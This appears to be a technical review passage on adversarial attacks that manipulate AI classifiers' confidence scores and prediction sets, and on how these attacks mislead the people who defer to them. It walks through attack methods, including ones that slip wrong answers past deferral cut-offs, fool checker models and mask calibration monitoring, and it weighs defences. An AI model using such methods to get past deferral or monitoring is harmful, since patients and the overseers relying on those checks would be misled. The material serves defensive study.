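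People who were warned that the confidence scores were unreliable also trusted the AI's answers less. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it. Yet the AI was right 70% of the time, which is better than most people managed alone. The sensible correction would have been to read 80% confidence as 70% and keep using the AI. The experiment did not test why trust fell, but Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and take overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for a lack of skill.

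The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive a warning. Still, a hospital that discovers tampering should probably not expect a general warning to staff to restore good decisions. A warning that named the affected scans might work better, but neither experiment tested one.

These experiments probably understate what an attacker could do. The researchers shifted average confidence by only ten points, whether or not the answer was right. An attacker could target the wrong answers and shift confidence in them much further, as in the earlier chest scan example, where confidence rose from 70% to 96%.

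### Errors that make people abandon a good model

Some attackers may want people to stop using a system that works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, investigated which planted errors most reduce people's reliance on a model. Their 225 participants sorted photographs of birds into nine types with the help of a model that was 96% accurate. The researchers perturbed five of the first 16 photographs so that the model named the wrong bird. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others picked photographs on which they predicted people would be sure of their own answer. They based these predictions on the answers of 179 other people who had labelled birds without help.

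Everyone then labelled ten more photographs, with no attacks, and the model was right every time. Participants who had seen the model fail on easy birds ended up agreeing with it less often on these ten (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched from their own answer to the model's. It also made no significant difference whether the model named a random wrong bird or the least similar one.

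The effect was small, with the choice of photographs explaining about 2% of the variation in how much people relied on the model. Since every group experienced five attacks, the experiment compares two ways of attacking but can't measure how much the attacks reduced reliance compared with no attack.

The result still makes sense, because people can judge a model only on cases they can check. An attacker who makes the model err on scans that any physician can read might therefore lead physicians to ignore it on scans they can't read. Very low confidence on an obviously clear scan might have a similar effect, but Lu and colleagues did not test this, since they changed the model's answers and not its confidence.

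### Explanations for wrong answers

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and readers may take fluent reasons as a sign that the answer is reliable. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, 10 with the right answer and 30 with a wrong one. For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

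People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was practically the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The most convincing explanations of wrong answers tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert would.

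The near-equality of 4.53 and 4.59 is less striking because it excludes the cases in which people knew enough to judge the answer themselves, where trust differed most. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand. The experiment measured trust, not decisions, so it does not show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers. It does suggest that an explanation offers little protection to people who cannot check the answer independently, who probably need an uncertainty estimate most.

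### Can human checking stop an attack?

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a human in the loop may be the most robust defence against adversarial inputs, because those inputs by definition do not fool people. The defence depends on the person examining the input closely, which an overconfidence attack can prevent.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that human checking changes which attacks work. If a driver brakes when the car misreads a stop sign, the attack has fooled the model but caused no accident. But the driver's trust depends on how the car has performed so far, and an attacker can exploit that. They support this argument with a mathematical model and simulations, without human participants.

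In a simplified version of their model, a person handling ten cases accepts an AI's answers until it visibly fails, then works alone. Suppose the person is wrong on 10% of cases, the AI is wrong on 20%, and an attack always causes an error if the person accepts the AI's answer. With no attack, we expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 errors. An attack on the first case causes one error, and the person then handles nine cases alone, for an expected total of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. An attack on the last case gives 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8. The early attack reduces expected errors because it makes the person stop using an AI that is less accurate than they are.

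This reverses if the AI is the better of the two:

| Error rates | No attack | Attack on first case | Attack on last case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 10%, AI 20% | 2.0 errors | 1.9 errors | 2.8 errors |
| Person 20%, AI 10% | 1.0 error | 2.8 errors | 1.9 errors |

So whether an attacker should preserve trust or destroy it depends on whether the person or the model is more accurate. Lu and colleagues studied attacks that destroy trust in a model that was nearly always right, so people did worse when they ignored it. The 2025 paper by Fan and colleagues concentrates on attacks that preserve trust.

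With two attacks and the first pair of error rates, Fan and colleagues found that attacking the first and last cases causes the most errors. If trust returns after three cases, this gives 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.3 errors, compared with 2.7 for attacking the last two cases, where the second attack is wasted because the person has already stopped trusting the AI. However, in their calculation trust recovers between two separated attacks but not after a single early one. In their simulations of ten cases, two attacks did more harm than any larger number, because more frequent failures made the simulated person ignore the AI.

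The formula for trust is an assumption, and real people may regain trust much faster or slower. There is little research to check the formula against. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors.

### Two trials of prediction sets

A prediction set might be harder to misread than a percentage because it shows the alternatives. In a trial with 450 participants, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether such sets help people with three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of help, so that both contained the correct answer about equally often, and told participants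 what the coverage was.

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers. The sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and people could judge from their length how uncertain the model was. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers used a less efficient method that increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although they had not planned this comparison in advance.

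Even with prediction sets, people were less accurate than the model's top answer alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time and participants were right 59% of the time. Participants chose an answer outside the set in 8% of cases, and the set lacked the right answer in about 8% of cases. Together, these cases account for at most about 16 points of the participants' 41% error rate. So in at least a quarter of all cases, participants chose a wrong answer from a set that contained the right one.

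Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They analysed data from 599 people, who each labelled 16 images using 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with 95% coverage. Four images were ordinary. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12, which made them unlike the model's training images.

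On corrupted images that were easy for the model, people were least accurate with prediction sets, at 79.5%, compared with 89.6% with the top answer alone. The sets were most useful on corrupted images that were hard for the model. Zhang and colleagues split these hard images into those with shorter sets and those with longer sets. The figures in brackets in the table show how often the display included the correct answer.

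| Hard corrupted images | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

On images with longer prediction sets, people who saw the set did better than those who saw the other AI displays, but no better than those with no AI. People did worst when they saw ten suggestions that usually left out the correct answer, scoring 22 points below people with no AI.

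The two trials are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible answers, and their prediction sets were shorter than the three-answer list used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 labels, and many of their sets had far more than ten. Both found that people usually do better with shorter sets when the model is working as expected.

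### Why this was not a test of a broken guarantee

Heavy blur breaks the assumption that new images resemble the calibration images, so the 95% guarantee no longer applied to the corrupted images. However, the sets that Zhang and colleagues showed for those images still contained the truth 95% of the time, so their study did not test what happens when sets contain the truth less often than promised.

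Coverage stayed high because the sets grew. Blur made the model spread its probability over more labels, so the method had to list more of them to reach its threshold. For hard images, the median set had 15 labels without corruption and 59 with one kind of blur. Participants therefore saw long lists that nearly always included the correct label.

Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, wrote in a blog post that the team would ideally have tested cases where the stated coverage was false. That would have required hand-picking images, because coverage stayed above 80% across all the corrupted images they generated.

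An attacker can perturb an input to make the model confident in a wrong answer, so that the prediction set stays short and leaves out the correct answer. Blur is not designed to fool anyone, and an attacker has no reason to make the model less sure in general. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial attacks to future work, but they suspect that people would choose from the set less often if it were less likely to contain the correct answer.

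Their own results give some reason to doubt this. For the corrupted images, nearly half of the participants with prediction sets took every answer from the set, although they could search all 1,000 labels. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from the set about as often as its stated coverage would suggest. They may have believed the stated figure, in which case a false one would mislead them, or they may have recognised when the correct answer was missing from the set, in which case it might not. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because the stated coverage was accurate.

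### What is a prediction set for?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic problem in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A prediction set doesn't show how likely each of its answers is, so there is no single best way to use it to minimize expected loss. With calibrated probabilities, people can weight the loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss, at least if they know nothing relevant that the model doesn't.

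Suppose a surgeon must decide whether to operate on a patient with a spot on the lung. Operating on someone without a tumour does 1 unit of harm, and failing to operate on a tumour does 2, so the surgeon should operate if the probability of a tumour is above one third. For one patient, the model estimates a 62% probability of a benign spot, 25% of a tumour and 13% of an infection. For another, it estimates 45%, 42% and 13%. If the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%, both patients get "benign or tumour". The surgeon should operate only on the second patient, but cannot distinguish the two using the prediction sets alone.

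Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which people might use a set anyway, and an attack affects each of them differently.

A physician might form an opinion first and then check it against the prediction set. Suppose she gives a tumour a probability of 1/2, a benign spot 1/3 and an infection 1/6, and then sees the set "benign or tumour" with 90% coverage. In one strategy that Hullman and colleagues describe, she assigns a total of 90% to the listed diagnoses, in proportion to her original probabilities, and 10% to the rest. Her probability of a tumour becomes 0.9 × (1/2)/(5/6) = 54%. If an attacker changes the set to "benign or infection", her probability of a tumour becomes 10%. This reasoning is mistaken even without an attack, because the 90% is an average over patients. But the mistake is easy to make, and it gives the attacker a lot of influence over a physician whose first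 opinion was correct.

A cautious surgeon might instead choose the action with the least bad worst case among the diagnoses on the list. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this is the best strategy for someone who knows only the list and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case. With "benign or tumour", the largest loss is 1 from operating and 2 from waiting, so the surgeon operates on both patients. An attacker can then cause unnecessary operations by adding "tumour" to lists, even if the lists still contain the true diagnosis.

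Someone could also learn from past cases how often patients given each list had a tumour. This would work well until an attack changed the relationship between lists and diagnoses.

The critique has limits. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people don't use probabilities ideally either, as the experiment with city photographs also shows. Showing more information can solve some of the problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sorted each set by the model's confidence. But sorting brings back the scores that the set was supposed to make unnecessary, and an attacker can manipulate those too. The critique also applies to the trials, which counted right answers even though a physician may care far more about missing a tumour than about ordering an unnecessary test.

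### Two idealised users

The effect of tampering with a prediction set depends on how well its user chooses from it. At one extreme, a recogniser always identifies the true diagnosis if it is in the set. At the other, a guesser picks a diagnosis from the set at random, another strategy that Hullman and colleagues consider. Neither ever chooses a diagnosis outside the set.

Suppose the correct diagnosis is a tumour and the list is "benign or tumour". A recogniser, who always spots the correct diagnosis if it is listed, will be right, while a guesser, who picks from the list at random, has a 50% chance. If an attacker removes "tumour", both will be wrong. If the attacker adds "infection" instead, the recogniser will still be right, but the guesser's chance falls to 33%.

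Across a whole hospital, the recogniser's accuracy equals the coverage. The guesser's accuracy is the average of 1/(length of the list) over all patients, counting zero when the true diagnosis is missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 300 get all three diagnoses, 200 get two and 500 get one. The true diagnosis is missing from 20 of the lists of two and 80 of the lists of one. The recogniser is right for 900 patients, and the guesser for an average of 300/3 + 180/2 + 420 = 610.

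Now suppose an attacker can change 100 of the lists that contain the truth.

| Change to 100 lists | Coverage | Recogniser | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| Two diagnoses grow to three | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Truth removed from lists of two | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Single right diagnosis replaced by a wrong one | 80% | 80% | 51% |

Removing the true diagnosis from a list harms both users, and it harms the guesser most when that was the only diagnosis listed. Adding a diagnosis harms only the guesser, and a hospital that monitors coverage would not detect it. If the attacker put all three diagnoses on every list, coverage would be 100% and the guesser would be right for a third of patients. The recogniser would still be right every time, but would not need the model, because the full list is the same for every patient.

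Real people fall between these extremes, which the next table compares with the results of the two trials. The guesser's accuracy is a rough estimate, equal to the coverage divided by the average set size.

| Task | Average set | Guesser | People | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments (Cresswell and colleagues) | 2.5 | 37% | 59% | 92% |
| Hard ordinary images, shorter sets (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | 11% | 74% | 90% |
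| Hard ordinary images, longer sets (Zhang and colleagues) | 52 | 2% | 53% | 90% |
| Hard corrupted images, shorter sets (Zhang and colleagues) | 30 | 3% | 45% | 90% |

People did much better than guessing when they could see for themselves what an image showed. They were closest to guessing on the emotion task, where the list was short but the options were hard to tell apart. A physician choosing between two diagnoses that look alike on a scan may be in a similar position. If so, adding a third diagnosis to the list would do real harm.

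No participant in these two trials saw a set that an attacker had altered, so the effect of such attacks on people has to be inferred. The evidence is better for missing answers than for added ones, because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned people to see ten suggestions, which usually omitted the correct answer on some images. But those suggestions came with probabilities and no coverage guarantee, and people might trust a list more if told that it contains the correct answer 95% of the time.

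### Should people have to choose from the set?

The two idealised users always choose from the list, but a physician can choose an answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez proposed removing that option. In their experiment, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, some participants had to choose from the prediction set while others could choose any of 16 labels. The results suggested that people are more accurate when they have to choose from the set, provided that the model is well calibrated. Cresswell and colleagues object that the experiment did not include people working without assistance, so it shows that restricting choice can help but not that prediction sets do.

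Zhang and colleagues let participants choose freely, because even a wrong suggestion can be a useful clue. For example, someone who sees several dog breeds on a list may realise that the picture shows a different breed.

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set helps when they would otherwise reject a list that contains the truth, and harms when they would have found an answer that the list omits. The net effect depends on coverage, which is how often the list contains the truth. As an invented example, suppose that physicians who may leave the list do so for 10% of patients whose true diagnosis is on it, and are then always wrong. If they had to choose from the list, they would be right for half of those patients. When the true diagnosis is missing from the list, physicians who may leave it find the diagnosis 30% of the time, while those who must choose from it never do. At these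 rates, the requirement improves accuracy only if coverage is above about 86%.

With 90% coverage and 1,000 patients, restricting physicians' choice gains 900 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 45 right diagnoses and loses 100 × 0.3 = 30, a net gain of 15. If an attack reduces coverage to 70%, the restriction gains 35 and loses 90, so 55 more patients get a wrong diagnosis than without it. Gains and losses are equal at about 86% coverage. A hospital that restricted its physicians because of a successful trial would therefore be relying on coverage staying near the trial's level.

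Allowing physicians to choose a diagnosis outside the list helps only if they do so. In this example, physicians with that freedom recover 30% of the diagnoses that an attacker removes. The real figure could be much lower for a physician who has 200 scans to read and sees a single plausible diagnosis with a stated coverage of 90%.

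## Attacks that change confidence but not the predicted answer

An attacker who can alter a scan before it reaches the model has an optimisation problem to solve. Among all changes δ to the image x that stay within the size limit ε, the attacker looks for the one that makes the uncertainty measure U as low or as high as possible. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues wrote this as

minimise γ × U(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε,

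where γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack and γ = −1 an underconfidence attack. To leave the diagnosis alone, the attacker adds the condition that the most probable answer stays the same.

A common choice for U is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p ln p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. For the earlier chest scan, the probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give an entropy of 0.80. The overconfidence attack lowers this to 0.19, and the underconfidence attack raises it to 1.08, close to the maximum for three answers, ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

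### One small step per image

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv published the first general attack that changes a model's confidence but not its predicted answer. The attack requires the true answer for each image.

1. For every pixel, compute whether brightening it would raise or lower the model's confidence in its answer.
2. If the answer is right, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel the other way.
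3. If the predicted answer has changed, halve ε and try again.

Such a crude attack can work because even partial success does damage. A confidence attack does some harm as soon as one wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than one right answer, whereas an ordinary attack achieves nothing unless it pushes an input across the boundary between two answers.

They tested it on ImageNet with EfficientNet-B0, a network that classified 77.67% of the photographs correctly. To measure the damage, they took the error rate among the answers a user would keep and averaged it over every possible confidence cut-off. With ε = 0.005, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, this average error rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. Almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong. Accuracy over all the photographs stayed at 77.67%, because step 3 rules out any change that would affect it.

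These changes are almost too small to be practical. An ε of 0.005 is 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, and after the halving in step 3 the average change was about 0.65. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the altered picture would probably distort much of the attack. But larger changes also worked when Galil and El-Yaniv computed them on ten other networks and used only the target model's predicted labels. With an average change of about seven levels, the average error reached 30.1%.

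### Do several models give safer estimates?

Many systems estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions disagree. Monte Carlo dropout gets these predictions by running one network many times with random parts switched off, while a deep ensemble gets them from several separately trained networks. Deterministic uncertainty quantification instead runs one network once and measures how far the input image lies from the typical example of each class.

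In their 2023 experiments, Ledda and colleagues attacked all three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε from 1/255 to 8/255. Their most effective attack on the first two methods raises the average probability of the answer the model already ranks highest, which makes the separate predictions agree. Ensembles of five networks were the least robust. At 8/255, the variance between their predictions fell to about 0.000001, while the variance for dropout fell from a similar starting level to about 0.0001.

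The same experiments tested whether uncertainty still flags images from classes the model wasn't trained on. The researchers mixed 900 of these unfamiliar images with 600 CIFAR-10 images. Every answer on the unfamiliar images is wrong, so a useful measure should reject them first, and without an attack all the methods did this reasonably well. As the researchers increased the perturbation of the unfamiliar images, the models began rejecting familiar images first instead. A hospital would face the same problem if its model were trained on only three diagnoses and a patient had a fourth disease, because the attack would remove the high uncertainty that was the only warning of a wrong diagnosis.

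Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, had found ensembles more resilient than a single network. This table gives their measure, the error rate averaged over all cut-offs, for networks of the same design when the attacker knows everything about them.

| Largest change ε | One network | Ensemble of 3 | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
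| 0.005 | 55.5% | 53.3% | 52.3% | 51.1% |

The two findings are compatible. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout and allowed changes up to six times as large as those in the last row. The ensemble's advantage has already almost disappeared by that row. An ensemble probably helps more if the attacker knows only one of its members. When Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence attacks on one network and applied them to an average of that network and a different one, the calibration error stayed below 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the attacked network alone.

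Networks that represent uncertainty more explicitly are vulnerable too. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a small Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Small changes to input images greatly shifted the network's uncertainty, but lowering it on unfamiliar images was harder than raising it on familiar ones.

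### Damage to calibration

Obadinma and colleagues tested attacks that target calibration directly. These included overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, a "maximum miscalibration" attack that raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, and an attack that gives each image a random target confidence. In the results below, the attacker could only query the model and see its scores. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the ResNet-50 was right 88.1% of the time and the vision transformer 93.5%, with or without an attack.

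| Attack | ResNet-50: calibration error | ResNet-50: mean confidence | Transformer: calibration error | Transformer: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 92% | 0.064 | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.043 | 97% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 47% | 0.572 | 40% |
| Random | 0.558 | 51% | 0.549 | 47% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50% | 0.616 | 43% |

The overconfidence attack raised the transformer's mean confidence to 97%, so a rule that defers cases below 80% would catch very few mistakes. It also lowered the transformer's calibration error, because the model had been underconfident and higher scores brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. A hospital that monitored calibration error would therefore see an improvement rather than a sign of the attack.

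Obadinma and colleagues also derive the upper limit on the calibration error an attack can cause. Suppose a model chooses among K possible answers and is right in a fraction q of cases. The worst attack raises the confidence of every wrong answer to 1, which contributes 1 − q to the error. It lowers the confidence of every right answer to just above 1/K, the lowest level at which it can still be the top answer, which contributes q(1 − 1/K). The limit is the sum of the two, 1 − q/K. For a model that is right on 90% of scans and chooses among three diagnoses, the limit is 1 − 0.90/3 = 0.70.

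Lowering confidence took far fewer queries than raising it. For images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, it took an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by at least ten points and 36.5 to raise it by nearly as much. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. Part of the difference arises because going from 90% to 99% changes the log-odds by 2.40, while going from 90% to 80% changes them by only 0.81.

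Standard attack detectors did worse on confidence attacks than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one detector perfectly separated ordinary query-based attacks from clean images but performed close to chance on overconfidence attacks. Another detector still did fairly well, and on traffic signs all three detectors worked well against attackers with full access.

Checking calibration on labelled cases would reveal most of the attacks in the table. However, *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the owner withdraws a model whenever its calibration looks abnormal, an attacker can make it look abnormal to force a shutdown.

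### Attacks without the true answer

An attacker who wants to raise confidence only in wrong answers has to know which ones are wrong. A recent experiment suggests this is less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer written questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and discarded any change that altered even one character of the model's answer.

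They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. They tried seven methods of getting confidence from inside each model, such as using the probability of the answer's words or training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Without an attack, the typical value was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew the right answers, it fell below 0.5 in 83 of 84 combinations of model, question set and method, and usually to almost zero.

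The attacker then used the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. In tests on two of the seven methods, the ranking was still worse than chance for every model and question set.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the model is wrong on 20 of the 800 scans above the 80% cut-off and on 80 of the 200 below it. Suppose an attacker, without knowing any of the diagnoses, moves every scan to the other side of the cut-off. The hospital then accepts the model's answers on the 200 difficult scans, and only 120 of them are right. Accuracy among accepted answers falls from 97.5% to 60%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by accepting all 1,000 answers. Physicians would notice that they had 800 scans to read instead of 200. To avoid this, an attacker could raise the low scores above the cut-off and leave the high ones alone, and the hospital would accept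 all 100 wrong answers.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulated deferral system. In the worst case, the system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before the attack. When the attack targeted the deferral system itself, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers. This held for every model and question set.

A second, independent model was also given the image, question and answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Its ranking score averaged 0.66 without an attack and 0.57 on images designed to fool the first model. The score fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to that model. A separate checker therefore helps as long as attackers can't query or access it.

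The attack requires full access to the answering model and a new computation for each image. The perturbations do not transfer well to other models, and some are visible on close inspection. JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by a quarter to two thirds. When the answers were long, some confidence measures still performed better than chance on two of the four models.

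### Adversarial training

The standard defence against attacks that cause wrong answers is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer computes the perturbation that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the perturbed image. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, so no special defence is needed.

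Their theory covers two possible answers. Suppose that 90% of images like this one show a tumour, so the ideal probability is z = 0.90. Ordinary training with enough data leads the model to report z. Now let an attacker shift the reported probability by up to β in either direction. The training loss is lowest when the model reports

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With β = 0.20, this gives 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.74. The attacker can move the reported probability anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94. Even at 0.54, "tumour" remains the more probable answer, and 0.94 is only four points above the true 90%. But the model is underconfident by 16 points when nobody is attacking it.

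The hospital could try to correct this by rescaling the scores, but that would undo much of the protection. If it multiplied all log-odds by 2.1, the unattacked report would be back at 90%, but the attacker's range would run from 58% to 99.7%.

The researchers then attacked 23 adversarially trained image classifiers and measured the "uncertainty span" of each image, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy they could produce. For the chest scan in the earlier example, this is 1.08 − 0.19 = 0.89. As the theory predicts, most of the models were underconfident before any attack, and many stayed underconfident even after an overconfidence attack. One small CIFAR-10 model had the second-smallest average span, but it was right 86% of the time with an average confidence of only about 47%. A hospital that deferred every case below 80% confidence would get little use from it. The model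 with the smallest average span may be less robust than it appears, because its design interferes with the method the researchers used to compute attacks.

All 23 models had adversarial training, so these results do not show how much the training helped. Emde and colleagues compared models with and without it. The table shows the models' calibration errors before an attack and under the most damaging of four attacks, none of which changed a predicted answer.

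| Images and limit on change | Training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2/255 | ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |

Adversarial training clearly helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained model had a higher calibration error without an attack than the ordinary model had under the worst attack. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile therefore depends on the model and on how likely an attack is.

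In earlier experiments by Galil and El-Yaniv, adversarial training roughly halved the average error under attack at ε = 0.0005, from 29.2% to 14.5%, but the benefit disappeared at ε = 0.005. They reported no significant benefit from adversarial training, which understates the result at the smaller ε.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Another approach adjusts the model's scores without changing the model, usually by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on clean data. Obadinma and colleagues tested temperature scaling and other defences against their maximum miscalibration attack.

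| Defence for ResNet-50 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Error before attack, CIFAR-100 | Error after attack, CIFAR-100 | Error after attack, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Scores altered to mislead queries | 88% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.071 |
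| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but did almost nothing against the attack. The fifth row is AAA, an existing defence that slightly changes the reported scores so that an attacker who searches by querying the model goes in the wrong direction. It has no obvious way to stop an attacker who can compute on the model directly.

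Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, which squeezes low confidence scores into a narrow range near the top, on the basis that an accurate model should usually be confident. Its low calibration error is less reassuring than it looks because the method adjusts every score without identifying those an attacker has changed.

Suppose an attacker makes a hospital's model report 40% confidence on 900 correct diagnoses and 100% on 100 wrong ones. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.64. If the hospital compresses the confidence range from 33–100% to 85–100%, the 40% scores become 86.5% and the error falls to 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.22. However, every wrong diagnosis still has a higher score than every correct one, and if the hospital defers cases below 80% confidence, it would now defer none.

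### Certified calibration

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. Emde and colleagues therefore look for a certificate, which is a proven limit on the damage that any attack up to a stated size can do.

The method starts with randomised smoothing, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and combines the model's predictions. Known theorems limit how much a small change to the image can shift this combined result. For any change of total size R or less, the method can therefore guarantee that the predicted answer stays the same and that its confidence z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

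Emde and colleagues use the Brier score to turn these limits into a statement about calibration. The score is the average of (c − z)², the squared gap between correctness and confidence, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and z is the confidence. A lower score is better.

- A right answer contributes (1 − z)², which grows as confidence falls, so the worst case is z = l.
- A wrong answer contributes z², which grows with confidence, so the worst case is z = u.

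The attacker can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and each image has its own perturbation, so all the worst cases can happen together. The highest possible Brier score for N answers is therefore

(1/N) × [sum of (1 − l)² over right answers + sum of u² over wrong answers].

Suppose a model gives one right answer, with confidence certified to stay in [0.70, 0.95] under attack, and one wrong answer, with confidence certified to stay in [0.50, 0.80]. The worst-case Brier score is (0.30² + 0.80²)/2 = (0.09 + 0.64)/2 = 0.365. If the confidences were 0.85 and 0.60 without an attack, the score would be 0.191.

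Expected calibration error is harder to certify because it depends on how cases fall into bins. Suppose there are five equal bins and 0.80 belongs to the bin from 0.60 to 0.80. The Brier score is highest when the right answer has confidence 0.70 and the wrong answer 0.80. Both then fall in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the calibration error is 0.25. If the attacker raises the right answer's confidence to just above 0.80, it moves to the next bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two bins are then about 0.20 and 0.80, which doubles the calibration error to 0.50.

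Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the worst combination of confidences and bins. The solver found higher errors than the two alternatives they tried, but it may still miss the maximum. Its result is therefore an estimate of the worst case, whereas the Brier formula is proven.

For CIFAR-10 models with adversarial training, the estimated worst-case calibration error was 11% at an attack size of R = 0.05, 28% at R = 0.20 and 56% at R = 1.00. Further training on attacks aimed at calibration reduced the error at R = 1.00 to 47% but helped little at the two smaller sizes. All three sizes are modest, because R measures the combined change to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. R = 0.20 would allow a change of about one brightness level in each number. Changing every number by 8/255, as in many of the attacks above, would require R = 1.74.

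*CalCErt* (2026) extends certification to medical images and works with existing models without retraining them. It reports usable limits on calibration across 11 classification tasks and four types of network, and presents its method as a first step.

Even a valid certificate covers only small changes to the input, so it does not apply to a cropped image, a sticker on a road sign or tampered training data. Emde and colleagues calculate it only for images on which the predicted answer is also certified. At R = 1.00, their models had a certified correct answer for at most 38% of images. The calculation also requires knowing which answers are right, so the certificate describes a labelled test set, and the hospital has to assume that future patients resemble those in the set.

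A certificate for calibration also doesn't protect the ranking of answers by confidence. In the two-answer example, an attacker can lower the right answer's confidence to 0.70 and raise the wrong one's to 0.80 without leaving the certified limits. A hospital that sent every diagnosis with confidence below 0.75 to a physician would then review the right diagnosis and accept the wrong one.

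## Attacks on prediction sets: missing answers and oversized sets

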